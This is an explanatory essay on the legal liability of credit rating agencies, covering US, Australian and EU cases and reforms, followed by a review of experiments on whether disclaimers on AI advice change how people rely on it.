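American agencies could also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech. De Bruyne (2016) describes in *Liability of credit rating agencies* how they presented themselves as members of the financial press and their ratings as the "world's shortest editorials".

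The first part of the agencies' argument was that an opinion about the future cannot be proven false. A federal appeals court accepted this in 2007, in the software company Compuware's suit against Moody's. The judges saw a rating as a subjective weighing of complex factors and found no factual claim in it that a court could test.

If a court did find a false statement, the agencies fell back on the "actual malice" standard from the 1964 libel case *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, and it doesn't require ill will. An investor therefore has to show what the agency knew or chose to ignore, not just that a competent agency would have done better work, as in an ordinary negligence case. An agency that was merely careless is not liable under this standard.

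Courts did not always accept the comparison with journalism. In 2003 a federal appeals court rejected Fitch's claim that a reporter's privilege let it withhold documents from a lawsuit. Fitch had chosen what to rate based on its clients' needs rather than news value, and it had helped plan the deal it was rating, which reporters don't normally do.

Another defence was available only to agencies recognised by the SEC. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue experts whose work appears, with their consent, in the registration statement for a new security. An auditor who certified false accounts is liable unless it can show that it investigated properly and had good reason to believe them. SEC Rule 436(g) exempted recognised agencies by providing that their ratings did not count as an expert's contribution. So although American regulators used ratings to set insurers' capital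 requirements, they did not make the agencies liable for those ratings under section 11 as auditors were for accounts.

These defences usually worked. Robbins Geller Rudman & Dowd, a law firm that represents investors, quotes Reuters as reporting that investors failed to get past early motions in more than three dozen cases about mortgage-backed securities.

### An investment vehicle "structured by cows"

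One group of investors got further in court. They had bought notes from Cheyne, a structured investment vehicle (SIV), which is a company that sells short-term notes to buy longer-term assets that pay more. Morgan Stanley arranged the deal. S&P and Moody's gave the senior notes their highest ratings in 2005, and Cheyne failed two years later.

In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2009), a federal court in New York dismissed most of the claims but let the investors pursue the bank and the agencies for fraud. Judge Shira Scheindlin rejected the free-speech defence because the agencies had given these ratings "to a select group of investors rather than to the public at large" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings*, 2009). She also held that a disclaimer in the sales document did not protect the agencies,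 according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Civil Liability of Rating Agencies* (2010). PLANSPONSOR reported the investors' allegations that the agencies had charged more than three times their normal rate and that the fees depended on Cheyne getting the ratings it wanted.

Three years later, Scheindlin reviewed the evidence to decide whether a jury should hear the case. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co* (2012), she agreed with the agencies that ratings are opinions, but called them "fact-based opinions". Unlike someone who says they prefer one cuisine to another, an agency that publishes a rating also claims to have analysed data and reached a conclusion from them, and that claim can be false.

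To prove fraud, the investors had to show that the ratings were misleading and that the agencies had not believed them. Their evidence included messages in which Moody's lead analyst wrote that there was "no actual data backing the current model assumptions" and S&P's lead analyst wrote that there was "no science behind" its numbers. When one S&P analyst called a deal ridiculous in an instant message, another replied that S&P rated every deal: "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Scheindlin ruled that a reasonable jury could find fraud, but she did not decide whether the agencies had committed it.

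The agencies pointed to warnings in the sales documents that Cheyne might have to sell assets at a loss. Scheindlin answered that the investors knew Cheyne could fail, but were complaining that the agencies had misstated how likely this was and had not done the analysis that a rating implies. To defeat such a claim, a warning has to be specific and prominent and address the risk that the investor says was hidden. By this test, a general statement that investments can lose money does little to protect an agency that did not do that analysis.

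She then went through the investors one by one to see whether each had relied on the ratings.

- The investment adviser to one pension fund gave the ratings no weight in its own credit analysis, but would not have considered the notes without them. The claim survived, because a rating that opens the door can still be a substantial cause of the purchase.
- The adviser behind another investor, SEI, had done its own extensive analysis and needed only some rating, not a high one. Scheindlin dismissed SEI's claim.
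- King County, in Washington state, had made almost no enquiries, and a panel it appointed itself privately called its investment practices "atrocious". Its claim survived.

An investor who ignored the usual advice to study the security independently could therefore have a stronger case than one who followed it. Because reliance differed so much among investors, Scheindlin had also refused to let them sue as a single class. The parties settled in April 2013, two weeks before the trial, so no jury decided whether the agencies had committed fraud.

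Morgan Stanley had a simpler defense to the main fraud claim. It had stated in the sales documents that it took no responsibility for the ratings and had not checked them. Scheindlin ruled that only the agencies had made the ratings, so the bank could at most be liable for helping with someone else's fraud.

### CalPERS and the assets nobody could see

Agents of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, put $1.3 billion into top-rated notes from Cheyne and two other SIVs in 2006 and early 2007. CalPERS lost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps more than $1 billion. It sued the rating agencies for negligent misrepresentation, which is easier to prove than fraud because the investor need not show dishonesty.

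The agencies asked the court to dismiss the case under a California law against "SLAPPs", lawsuits meant to punish people for speaking out on public issues. In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014), the California Court of Appeal accepted that the law covered ratings but refused to dismiss the case because CalPERS had shown a probability of winning.

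The agencies' websites and articles, and the sales documents, carried the usual statements that ratings were subjective views, not facts, and that readers should do their own research before investing. But the SIVs kept the exact make-up of their assets confidential, so an investor who tried to follow this advice would have had little to examine. De Bruyne reports that the judges asked whether relying on the ratings was so unreasonable as to be "preposterous and irrational", and held that broad disclaimers did not make it so.

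The court did not decide whether the agencies had been negligent. S&P settled with CalPERS for $125 million in 2015, and Moody's settled for $130 million in 2016. CalPERS had alleged that an agency earned between $300,000 and $1 million for rating a typical SIV, compared with about $50,000 for a municipal bond of the same size. Each settlement was far larger than the alleged fees for rating the three SIVs in the case.

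### Telling the world and telling a few

The outcomes of both American cases depended partly on who received the ratings. US courts have tended to apply the actual-malice standard to ratings for the general public, because these contribute to public debate. A rating for a few selected buyers is closer to a professional service, so ordinary standards of care and honesty apply.

The distinction can be hard to apply. Law Journal Newsletters points out that agencies typically announce the ratings of privately sold notes on their websites and through the financial media, which is arguably publication. They had done this with the SIVs in the CalPERS case, but the California courts gave more weight to the fact that only large, qualified investors could buy the notes. De Bruyne adds that an agency's claim to free speech is weaker if it helped to design the security or if its fee depended on the rating.

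English law also limits liability by audience, but for a different reason. A speaker takes responsibility towards an identifiable person or group, not towards everyone who may come across the statement. In 2010 the London Playboy Club wanted to know whether a gambler's cheques were good. To keep the purpose private, it had an associated company ask his supposed bank, Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, which vouched for him up to £1.6 million a week. The bank held no account for him until two days later, and the club lost £802,940. In *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the bank, which had not known about the club.

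Judges want to avoid exposing a speaker to unlimited claims from strangers. The awkward result is that the more people a careless rating could hurt, the harder it is for any of them to sue. By the same logic, a private letter rating should get less protection than a published one. But an insurer that wanted a high rating so it could hold less capital has little reason to complain about it.

### How a volatile note got a AAA rating

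Investors finally won a judgment against a rating agency in Australia. In 2006 the bank ABN Amro invented the constant proportion debt obligation, or CPDO, which a witness described as "grotesquely complicated". This account follows the Federal Court of Australia's summary in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012).

Investors in a CPDO were in effect selling insurance. The CPDO collected premiums for covering defaults by companies in two credit indices, and it could insure up to 15 times the sum invested. Every six months it closed its contracts and opened new ones. The old contracts lost value if the price of this insurance, the credit spread, had risen, and gained value if it had fallen. After a loss, the CPDO sold more insurance, up to the cap, to try to win the money back. ABN Amro's own staff compared this to a gambler doubling his bets.

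The CPDO could either earn enough to stop betting and pay investors in full, or close when its assets fell below 10% of the original investment, leaving investors with almost nothing. With $100 invested and $1,500 of insurance sold, a 6% loss on the contracts would cost $90 and bring the CPDO to that 10% floor, ignoring the premiums it had earned.

S&P rated the CPDO by simulating its next ten years, generally 100,000 times. The CPDO could get a AAA rating only if it failed in less than 0.728% of the simulations. ABN Amro had hired two former S&P employees and knew the test, so it worked out assumptions under which the CPDO would pass and pressed S&P to use them.

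| Assumption | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's choice for the first CPDO | The evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of spreads | 25% | 15% | About 28% since the indices began |
| Long-term average spread, in basis points | 100 | 40 for one year, then 80 for nine | ABN Amro's figure was nearly double the historical average |
| Starting spread, in basis points | 36 | 36 | About 36 at first, but 29.4 by 31 October 2006 |
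| Gain from renewing contracts | 7% | 7% | Defensible, but without it the CPDO fell below investment grade |

S&P began with a volatility of 35%, which it had used for an earlier product based on the same indices. Under the bank's other assumptions, the CPDO could not get a AAA rating at 35%. ABN Amro then told S&P in writing, five times, that the actual volatility had been 15%, about half the true figure. The judge, Justice Jayne Jagot, could not establish where the 15% came from. S&P could easily have calculated the volatility itself but didn't.

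The CPDO did better in the model when the assumed long-term spread was high, so a high assumption was not cautious, even though higher spreads mean that investors expect more defaults. One possible reason is that the CPDO earned larger premiums while the model did not add the extra defaults that usually go with them. S&P's committee saw that the assumed 100 basis points was about twice the market's actual level and asked for a test with lower spreads. The CPDO passed with 40 basis points for the first year but failed with 40 for two years, and S&P based the rating on the one-year test. Jagot found no rational basis for that choice except that it produced a AAA.

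S&P then rated later versions even less carefully. For one issue in September 2006, it reused calculations from a month earlier, although spreads had since fallen to 31.85 basis points, a level at which the product failed the test. By October, S&P's staff had realised that low spreads ruled out a AAA and that 15% volatility was too low. On 31 October they gave a new issue a AAA anyway, without running the model, because ABN Amro described it as a copy of the previous one. In internal messages, staff referred to "a crisis in CPDO land", and a senior analyst wrote that the CPDO ratings "had nothing to do with the model".

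That last issue went to Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which town and shire councils in New South Wales trusted with their spare cash. It sold about A$16 million of the notes to 13 councils. Spreads widened and stayed wide in the financial crisis, and S&P cut the notes' rating to BBB+ in February 2008. LGFS's investment policy did not allow it to keep notes with that rating, so it had to sell its notes at a loss of nearly A$16 million. The councils held theirs until October and got back less than 10% of their money.

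Jagot found S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each liable for a third of the councils' losses. S&P and ABN Amro also had to share LGFS's loss equally. An appeal court largely upheld the judgment in June 2014. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) describes the judgment as probably the first against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct.

### Why the disclaimers did not help S&P

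S&P had told readers that its ratings were opinions, not investment advice, and that they should not rely on them in deciding what to buy. Jagot agreed that a rating is an opinion, and neither a guarantee nor advice. But she held that by assigning a AAA rating, S&P told investors that in its view the notes had an "extremely strong" capacity to pay, and that it had formed this view carefully and on reasonable grounds. On her reasoning, an agency is not liable just because its opinion proves wrong, but it can be liable if it formed that opinion carelessly or without reasonable grounds.

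The disclaimer about advice failed for the same reason, according to Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia*. The appeal judges accepted that S&P had not advised anyone to buy, but the councils were suing over its opinion about creditworthiness, which S&P had undertaken to provide.

Jagot noted that issuers pay for ratings because investors use them, and that S&P knew this. She reasoned that ratings would be futile if the instruction not to rely on them removed any duty to take care. CLMR's *Federal Court Ruling a Landmark Decision Against Credit Ratings Agency* reports that she thought it would have been "extraordinary" if the councils had not relied on S&P and LGFS. She also said that an agency hoping to exclude its liability would have to display the disclaimer far more prominently.

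Heller's disclaimer had worked because the bank gave a free answer to someone who had asked for it on those terms. S&P took a fee for a rating meant to help sell the notes, and it authorised ABN Amro to show the rating to buyers.

On appeal S&P admitted that the rating was flawed but denied owing the councils any duty. It had no contract with them and did not know who they were, and it feared claims from anyone who had read a rating. *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014) explains that this did not worry the judges because S&P knew the issue was A$40 million and the minimum purchase A$500,000, so there could be no more than 80 investors. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* stresses that the duty was also narrow, requiring S&P only to take reasonable care over its opinion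 about credit risk.

The judges also rejected the idea that the councils should have checked the rating themselves, since none of them could have evaluated it. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* quotes the judges as saying that council officers "could never have asked the right questions".

Clarke and Edwards doubt that an English court would go so far. They cite an English judge's remark that default risk is the one thing a sophisticated investor must have judged for itself, and they worry that compensating people who did not try to judge it will encourage more reliance on ratings. Their argument has some force for LGFS, a financial firm that wanted a high-yielding product to sell, but much less for a shire council. S&P complained that the ruling turned predictions into guarantees, but the court would not have held it liable for a AAA rating that was carefully prepared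 and proved wrong.

S&P has kept much the same wording. In its *Legal Disclaimer*, S&P Global instructs readers not to rely on its content and disclaims any duty to verify the information it receives. In the CPDO case, S&P had failed to verify ABN Amro's volatility figure, and the correct figure would have ruled out a AAA rating. The disclaimer may still help S&P in other countries, where courts are free to disagree with the Australian judges.

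### Who will sign for a rating?

In 2010 Congress tried to make the agencies more accountable by repealing Rule 436(g), in the same Act that ordered regulators to stop relying on ratings. After the repeal, a company needed an agency's written consent to mention its rating in the company's official sales document, and an agency that consented would be liable as an expert under section 11.

The agencies refused to consent to being named in sales documents. This blocked sales of asset-backed securities, such as securitisations of car loans, because SEC rules required the sales document to state the rating if the sale depended on one. The market froze within days. On 22 July 2010, the day after the Act became law, SEC staff wrote to Ford's lending company that they would not object if it left the ratings out. In November they extended this relief with no end date. A committee of the House of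 Representatives voted in 2011 to restore the exemption itself, but Congress never enacted the bill.

Partnoy calls this an end-run around the law, and the agencies did keep the business while avoiding the liability. But their refusal doesn't prove that they distrusted their own ratings, because even a careful agency might decline the risk or charge much more to accept it. S&P's highest disclosed fee on a $500 million corporate bond was $212,500. If such a bond lost a fifth of its value and the agency had to cover the whole loss, it would owe $100 million, about 470 times the fee.

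Congress also made it easier to begin a fraud case. Investors used to need facts that strongly suggested an intention to deceive. Now they need only facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the factual basis of its rating, or to have that basis verified by someone independent of the seller. An agency that knowingly accepted the seller's volatility figure without checking it would clearly be open to such a case.

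The European Union gave investors a right to sue rating agencies in 2013, through Article 35a of its regulation on the agencies. The investor must show that the agency broke one of the listed rules intentionally or through gross negligence, that this affected the rating, and that the investor reasonably relied on the rating. National law defines the important terms. The regulation also requires banks, insurers and similar institutions to assess credit risk themselves. A European institution that merely followed the rating may therefore lose its claim, whereas the Australian court protected the councils because they could not check the rating.

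In March 2015, the US Supreme Court took a position close to the Australian one in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare. It held that a sincere opinion in a sales document is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. But the opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would want to know. For example, a company might say it believes it is obeying the law without disclosing that it never asked a lawyer. The ruling applies to section 11, so the SEC's relief mostly prevents its use against the rating agencies.

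### The government's case against S&P

When the US Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion in February 2013, it avoided much of the argument about opinions by focusing on S&P's public promises that its ratings were objective, independent and free from business pressure. It alleged that S&P had broken those promises in rating mortgage securities and CDOs between 2004 and 2007. S&P replied that the promises were "puffery", vague boasting that no reasonable person takes literally. A federal judge rejected that argument in July. It was a strange argument for a rating agency to make, because investors have little use for an agency's opinion if its claim to be independent means nothing.

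In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that commercial concerns had influenced its decisions about updating its rating models. Moody's reached a similar settlement for almost $864 million in January 2017. Because both agencies settled, the cases produced no final ruling on whether the promises were fraudulent. Later that year, Partnoy concluded that litigation had not held the agencies to account, partly because they still argued that ratings were protected speech.

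### Did the threat of liability improve ratings?

In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no sign that they became more accurate. After the Act, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for companies that did not default within a year. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

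This could be because agencies are more likely to be sued for ratings that are too high than for ratings that are too low. Suppose an agency has 100 companies near the investment-grade line and expects two of them to default, but can't tell which. If it rates all 100 investment grade, it may face lawsuits over two. If it rates them all speculative, it gives 98 false warnings, but few investors will sue because a bond repaid them. The agency can therefore reduce its legal risk by lowering ratings, without learning anything more about the companies, which then pay higher interest.

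Dimitrov, Palia and Tang explain the results by the agencies' desire to protect their reputations after the financial crisis. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, and where S&P and Moody's therefore had more to lose. They controlled for the business cycle and for differences between companies, but the Act became law just after the crisis had damaged the agencies' reputations, so it's hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of that damage. Legal risk had also risen less than Congress intended, because the SEC had undone the change to section 11.

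The study covers corporate bonds, which the agencies had rated reasonably well before the crisis. Their worst failures were in securitisations, where extra caution might have been an improvement. After the Australian judgment, GlobalCapital's *Using S&P as a punchbag distracts from bigger questions* warned that lawsuits over mere incompetence would make agencies more cautious, as Dimitrov, Palia and Tang later found for corporate bonds. An agency that must pay whenever a highly rated bond fails can protect itself by rating everything lower. If it pays only for failing to take reasonable care, as in Australia, checking the volatility figure can protect it, provided that judges can tell a careless rating from an unlucky one. They could in the CPDO case because S&P's staff had written down what they were doing.

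The agencies' caution after 2010 also did not extend to private letter ratings. Drexler and Polacek found that these were about a notch too generous long after the Act and the first large settlements. The insurers that hold such ratings want them high and have little reason to sue.

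## Do warnings on AI output change how people use it?

Evidence from credit ratings cannot isolate the effect of an advisory label. Agencies routinely attach disclaimers to their ratings, so there is no comparison group of investors who saw the same ratings without them, and many investors had to use ratings regardless of the disclaimer. Experiments can isolate the effect by showing people identical advice and randomly assigning some of them to see a warning as well. Several teams have run such experiments, mostly with chatbot answers.

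### How researchers measure reliance

When the answer to a question is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice. People answer once alone, see the advice, and answer again. The weight is then:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone first answers 40, sees advice of 70 and settles on 61. The weight is (61 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 0.7, so this person moved seven-tenths of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely.

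The weight of advice doesn't show whether the person was right to move. If the true answer is 65, moving cut the error from 25 to 4, but if it is 50, moving raised the error from 10 to 11. A lower weight is therefore not necessarily an improvement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Testing for it requires measuring how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. People who reject correct advice are under-relying on it.

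General suspicion makes people reject more of an AI's wrong advice but follow less of its correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. Changing the interface changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell good advice from bad. With one version they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, and with another they followed 67.8% and rejected 43.8%.

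If a warning had the same effect as switching from the first version to the second, people would make 9.6 fewer correct decisions in every 100 cases where the AI is right and 8.4 more in every 100 where it is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that comes to 8.6 correct decisions lost and 0.8 gained per 100 cases. The warning would be worthwhile only if the AI were wrong more than half the time, or if following wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice. If it did ten times the harm, the warning would be worthwhile for any AI that was right less than about 90% of the time.

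*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that community health workers risk more harm by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a correct one. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, whereas one who accepts a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. The harms are more even in lending, where overriding a correct favourable score can deny a reliable applicant a loan. Under-reliance can also be the more common mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

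### A disclaimer tested against two alternatives

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025; first preprint December 2024) compared a warning with two other ways of making people more careful. The study gave 400 people in the United States four questions each. Two were hard logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with five possible answers each. The other two asked people to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Everybody answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for good answers. On the puzzles, the researchers made the advice wrong half the time.

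The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group saw plain advice. The second saw the same advice and a sentence asking them to verify it and adapt it to their problem, because the chatbot might not know their full context. The third saw advice with highlights on the words the model had been less sure of. The fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

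The table gives the results for the LSAT puzzles, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Uncertain words highlighted | Answer left implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice that would have helped | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected advice that would not have helped | 44% | 56% | 62%* | 63%* |
| Rate of following helpful advice ÷ rate of following unhelpful advice | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |

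*Significantly different from plain advice.

A ratio of 1 in the last row would mean that people followed good and bad advice equally often. The disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The other two measures had no significant effect on the ratio and seem to have made people reject more of both good and bad advice.

The result is fragile, however. Neither of the two rates behind the ratio differed significantly from its value under plain advice, though the second came close, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many puzzles they got right in the end. For the jars, the disclaimer did not improve the ratio at any of the three thresholds Bo and colleagues used to define following the advice. Across both tasks, they compared the ratio with plain advice twelve times. If those tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result almost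 half the time.

In the jar task, the disclaimer did lower the average weight people gave to the advice. The share who fully adopted unhelpful advice fell from 32% to 21%, but the share who fully adopted helpful advice also fell, from 47% to 39%, though the second drop could be due to chance. This is closer to general suspicion than to better judgement, and Bo and colleagues conclude that measures like these mostly reduce reliance without making it more appropriate.

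People in the study also reported how confident they were. On the puzzles, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer group was the only one whose confidence rose less after following bad advice than after following good advice.

The study conditions favored the disclaimer, because participants saw it four times in about ten minutes and committed to an answer before the advice appeared. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed warning to have less effect as people get used to it.

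### Later trials of general warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each written to fit either of two diagnoses. For each case, students chose a diagnosis and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. Students changed 15.9% of their answers with the warning and 15.3% without it.

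The trial is too small to rule out a real effect, since its margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds that a student changed their mind to more than doubling them. The students also took little notice of the advice, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on human and other advisers. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the students who changed their minds were mistaken.

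In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the same ChatGPT wording on deliberately slanted advice. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read an article, which for most of them was a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everybody. They then rated their agreement with statements on the subject. The ChatGPT warning changed neither their agreement nor their trust in AI. A longer, 174-word explanation of how AI comes to produce biased and false claims lowered people's trust in AI, but the article influenced them just as much.

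The second experiment, with 620 people, added a correction after the article, saying that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarising the criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence. When readers also saw the long warning, their views were indistinguishable from those of people who had not read the article. The correction alone did not reduce the article's influence significantly more than the long warning alone. The experiment does show that people can trust AI less in general and still believe a particular thing it told them. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers knew too little economics to find the flaws, in which case distrust would not have helped them decide which arguments to reject. Shire councils buying a complex note, or patients reading a diagnosis, are in much the same position.

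Other results are more favourable. In the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of patients' tissue with the help of a biased AI, and a warning made them adopt less of its bias. The warning was about the specific system they were about to use, and the first experiment tested the effect of emphasising how often its recommendations were wrong. The researchers invented the disease, the images and the AI, so participants had no earlier beliefs that might compete with the warning. This makes the warning's effect easier to isolate, but may also make it larger than it would be among people who have used a tool for months. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* calls the research on disclaimers inconclusive. It cites one study in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health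 professional.

Self-reports are mixed too. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 conversations between a patient and a chatbot, seven of them with a disclaimer. The disclaimer was associated with more willingness to seek a second opinion in some scenarios but not in others. The disclaimers differed in wording and the scenarios came in a fixed order, so the study can't separate the effect of the disclaimer from that of the conversation.

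### Telling people something they don't already know

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies to learn what happens when a company, hospital or employer offers an AI adviser under its own name. It separates three steps that a warning might affect: whether users become sceptical of an answer, whether they then check it, and whether the result changes their decision. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed, although they are among the easiest to deploy.

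The review found more promise in telling users where an AI tends to fail. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people catch its errors on three kinds of task. Few studies have tested such descriptions, and hardly any of the 18 studies observed a real organisation's adviser in use. Most recorded only the final decision, so when a warning failed, it is usually unclear whether people overlooked it or noticed it, checked and still missed the error.

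In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer lowered reliance somewhat without making people rate the advice as less accurate. This fits poorly with Blanchard and colleagues' interpretation of the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more easily than behaviour. The long warning about economics is a better example of that pattern.

General warnings may also do little because most people already think AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When respondents marked phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful, "Verify the results" got about four helpful marks for each unhelpful one, while "AI can make mistakes" got only about one and a half. Some respondents wanted to know how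 often the AI is wrong, on which subjects, and how they were supposed to check.

Several of the researchers work for Google, which has an interest in notices that users like, and a phrase that people prefer in a survey may not change what they do. Still, the respondents asked for the information that vendors' standard wording leaves out.

### When people stop noticing, or read the warning as honesty

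People tend to respond less to a warning each time it appears, an effect called habituation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on chatbots that manipulate their users, cites earlier research on computer-security warnings titled *From Warning to Wallpaper*. Advisory labels will probably have the same effect, because they appear on good and bad scores alike. A user who heeds the label for a month and finds nothing wrong comes to see the effort as wasted.

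There is little direct evidence on AI labels, since the trials described here lasted minutes and none followed the same users for weeks. There is a hint in the survey by Kelley and colleagues, where some respondents said they used to check AI answers but stopped as they came to trust the tool. Their trust may have been justified if the answers were good, but they would also be less likely to catch the next error.

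Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested whether more prominent disclaimers are more effective. Fifty-two people, most of them men and highly educated, rated short passages of advice on finance, health and AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 for the bold version, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for the small one, but these differences were not statistically significant. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question was a poor measure of how much the disclaimers influenced people.

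Todkar also collected comments. Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it made the AI seem aware of its limits and so more believable. If many people react this way, a warning could raise reliance. But a handful of comments is too few to tell how many do, and the study recorded stated trust, not decisions. This is weak evidence against disclaimers, but the possibility deserves a proper trial.

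### Risk scores shown to professionals

None of the experiments described here compared a numerical score labelled "advisory", "opinion" or "non-binding" with the same score unlabelled. This is a serious gap because professionals who use scores at work, unlike people answering puzzles online, have training, responsibility and often a long queue of cases. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have shown professionals wrong scores but have not tested labels on them.

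*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Beside each image was a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

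| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did better at resisting the suggestions, but even they gave the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is probably more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the radiologists were not deciding about real patients. However, they had the image and the skill to read it, so they could check the score independently.

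Telling professionals that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from relying on it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable, a stronger warning than vendors' labels give.

Training also has limits. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half received suggestions containing deliberate errors, and they scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the half who received suggestions without deliberate errors. The course did not stop the errors from affecting the physicians' reasoning, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

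Professionals may also distrust a recommendation and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations on average but accepted half of them. A company whose staff report scepticism in a survey therefore can't assume that they are overriding bad scores. Over-reliance isn't universal, though. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied more on correct than on incorrect advice and mostly kept to their own judgement.

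### Deciding first, seeing evidence and stating confidence

Asking people to make a decision before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Bo and colleagues and Kıyak and colleagues both made participants answer first, so their trials of warnings measured what a warning adds to that precaution. Neither trial shows how a warning would affect someone who sees the score on opening a file and so has no first answer to defend. Deciding first also takes longer, since the user does the whole task before getting any help.

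Showing people evidence makes an AI's answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a chatbot's explanations made people more likely to accept both its correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on incorrect answers, though people opened the links only 22% to 28% of the time.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two documents of evidence for each claim that opened at a click on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. Most (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% when it was wrong. Adding a written explanation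 made no significant difference to either figure.

This gap is wider than the one the disclaimer produced on the LSAT puzzles, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without them. The participants also spent about half an hour on eight claims, much longer than a busy office might allow.

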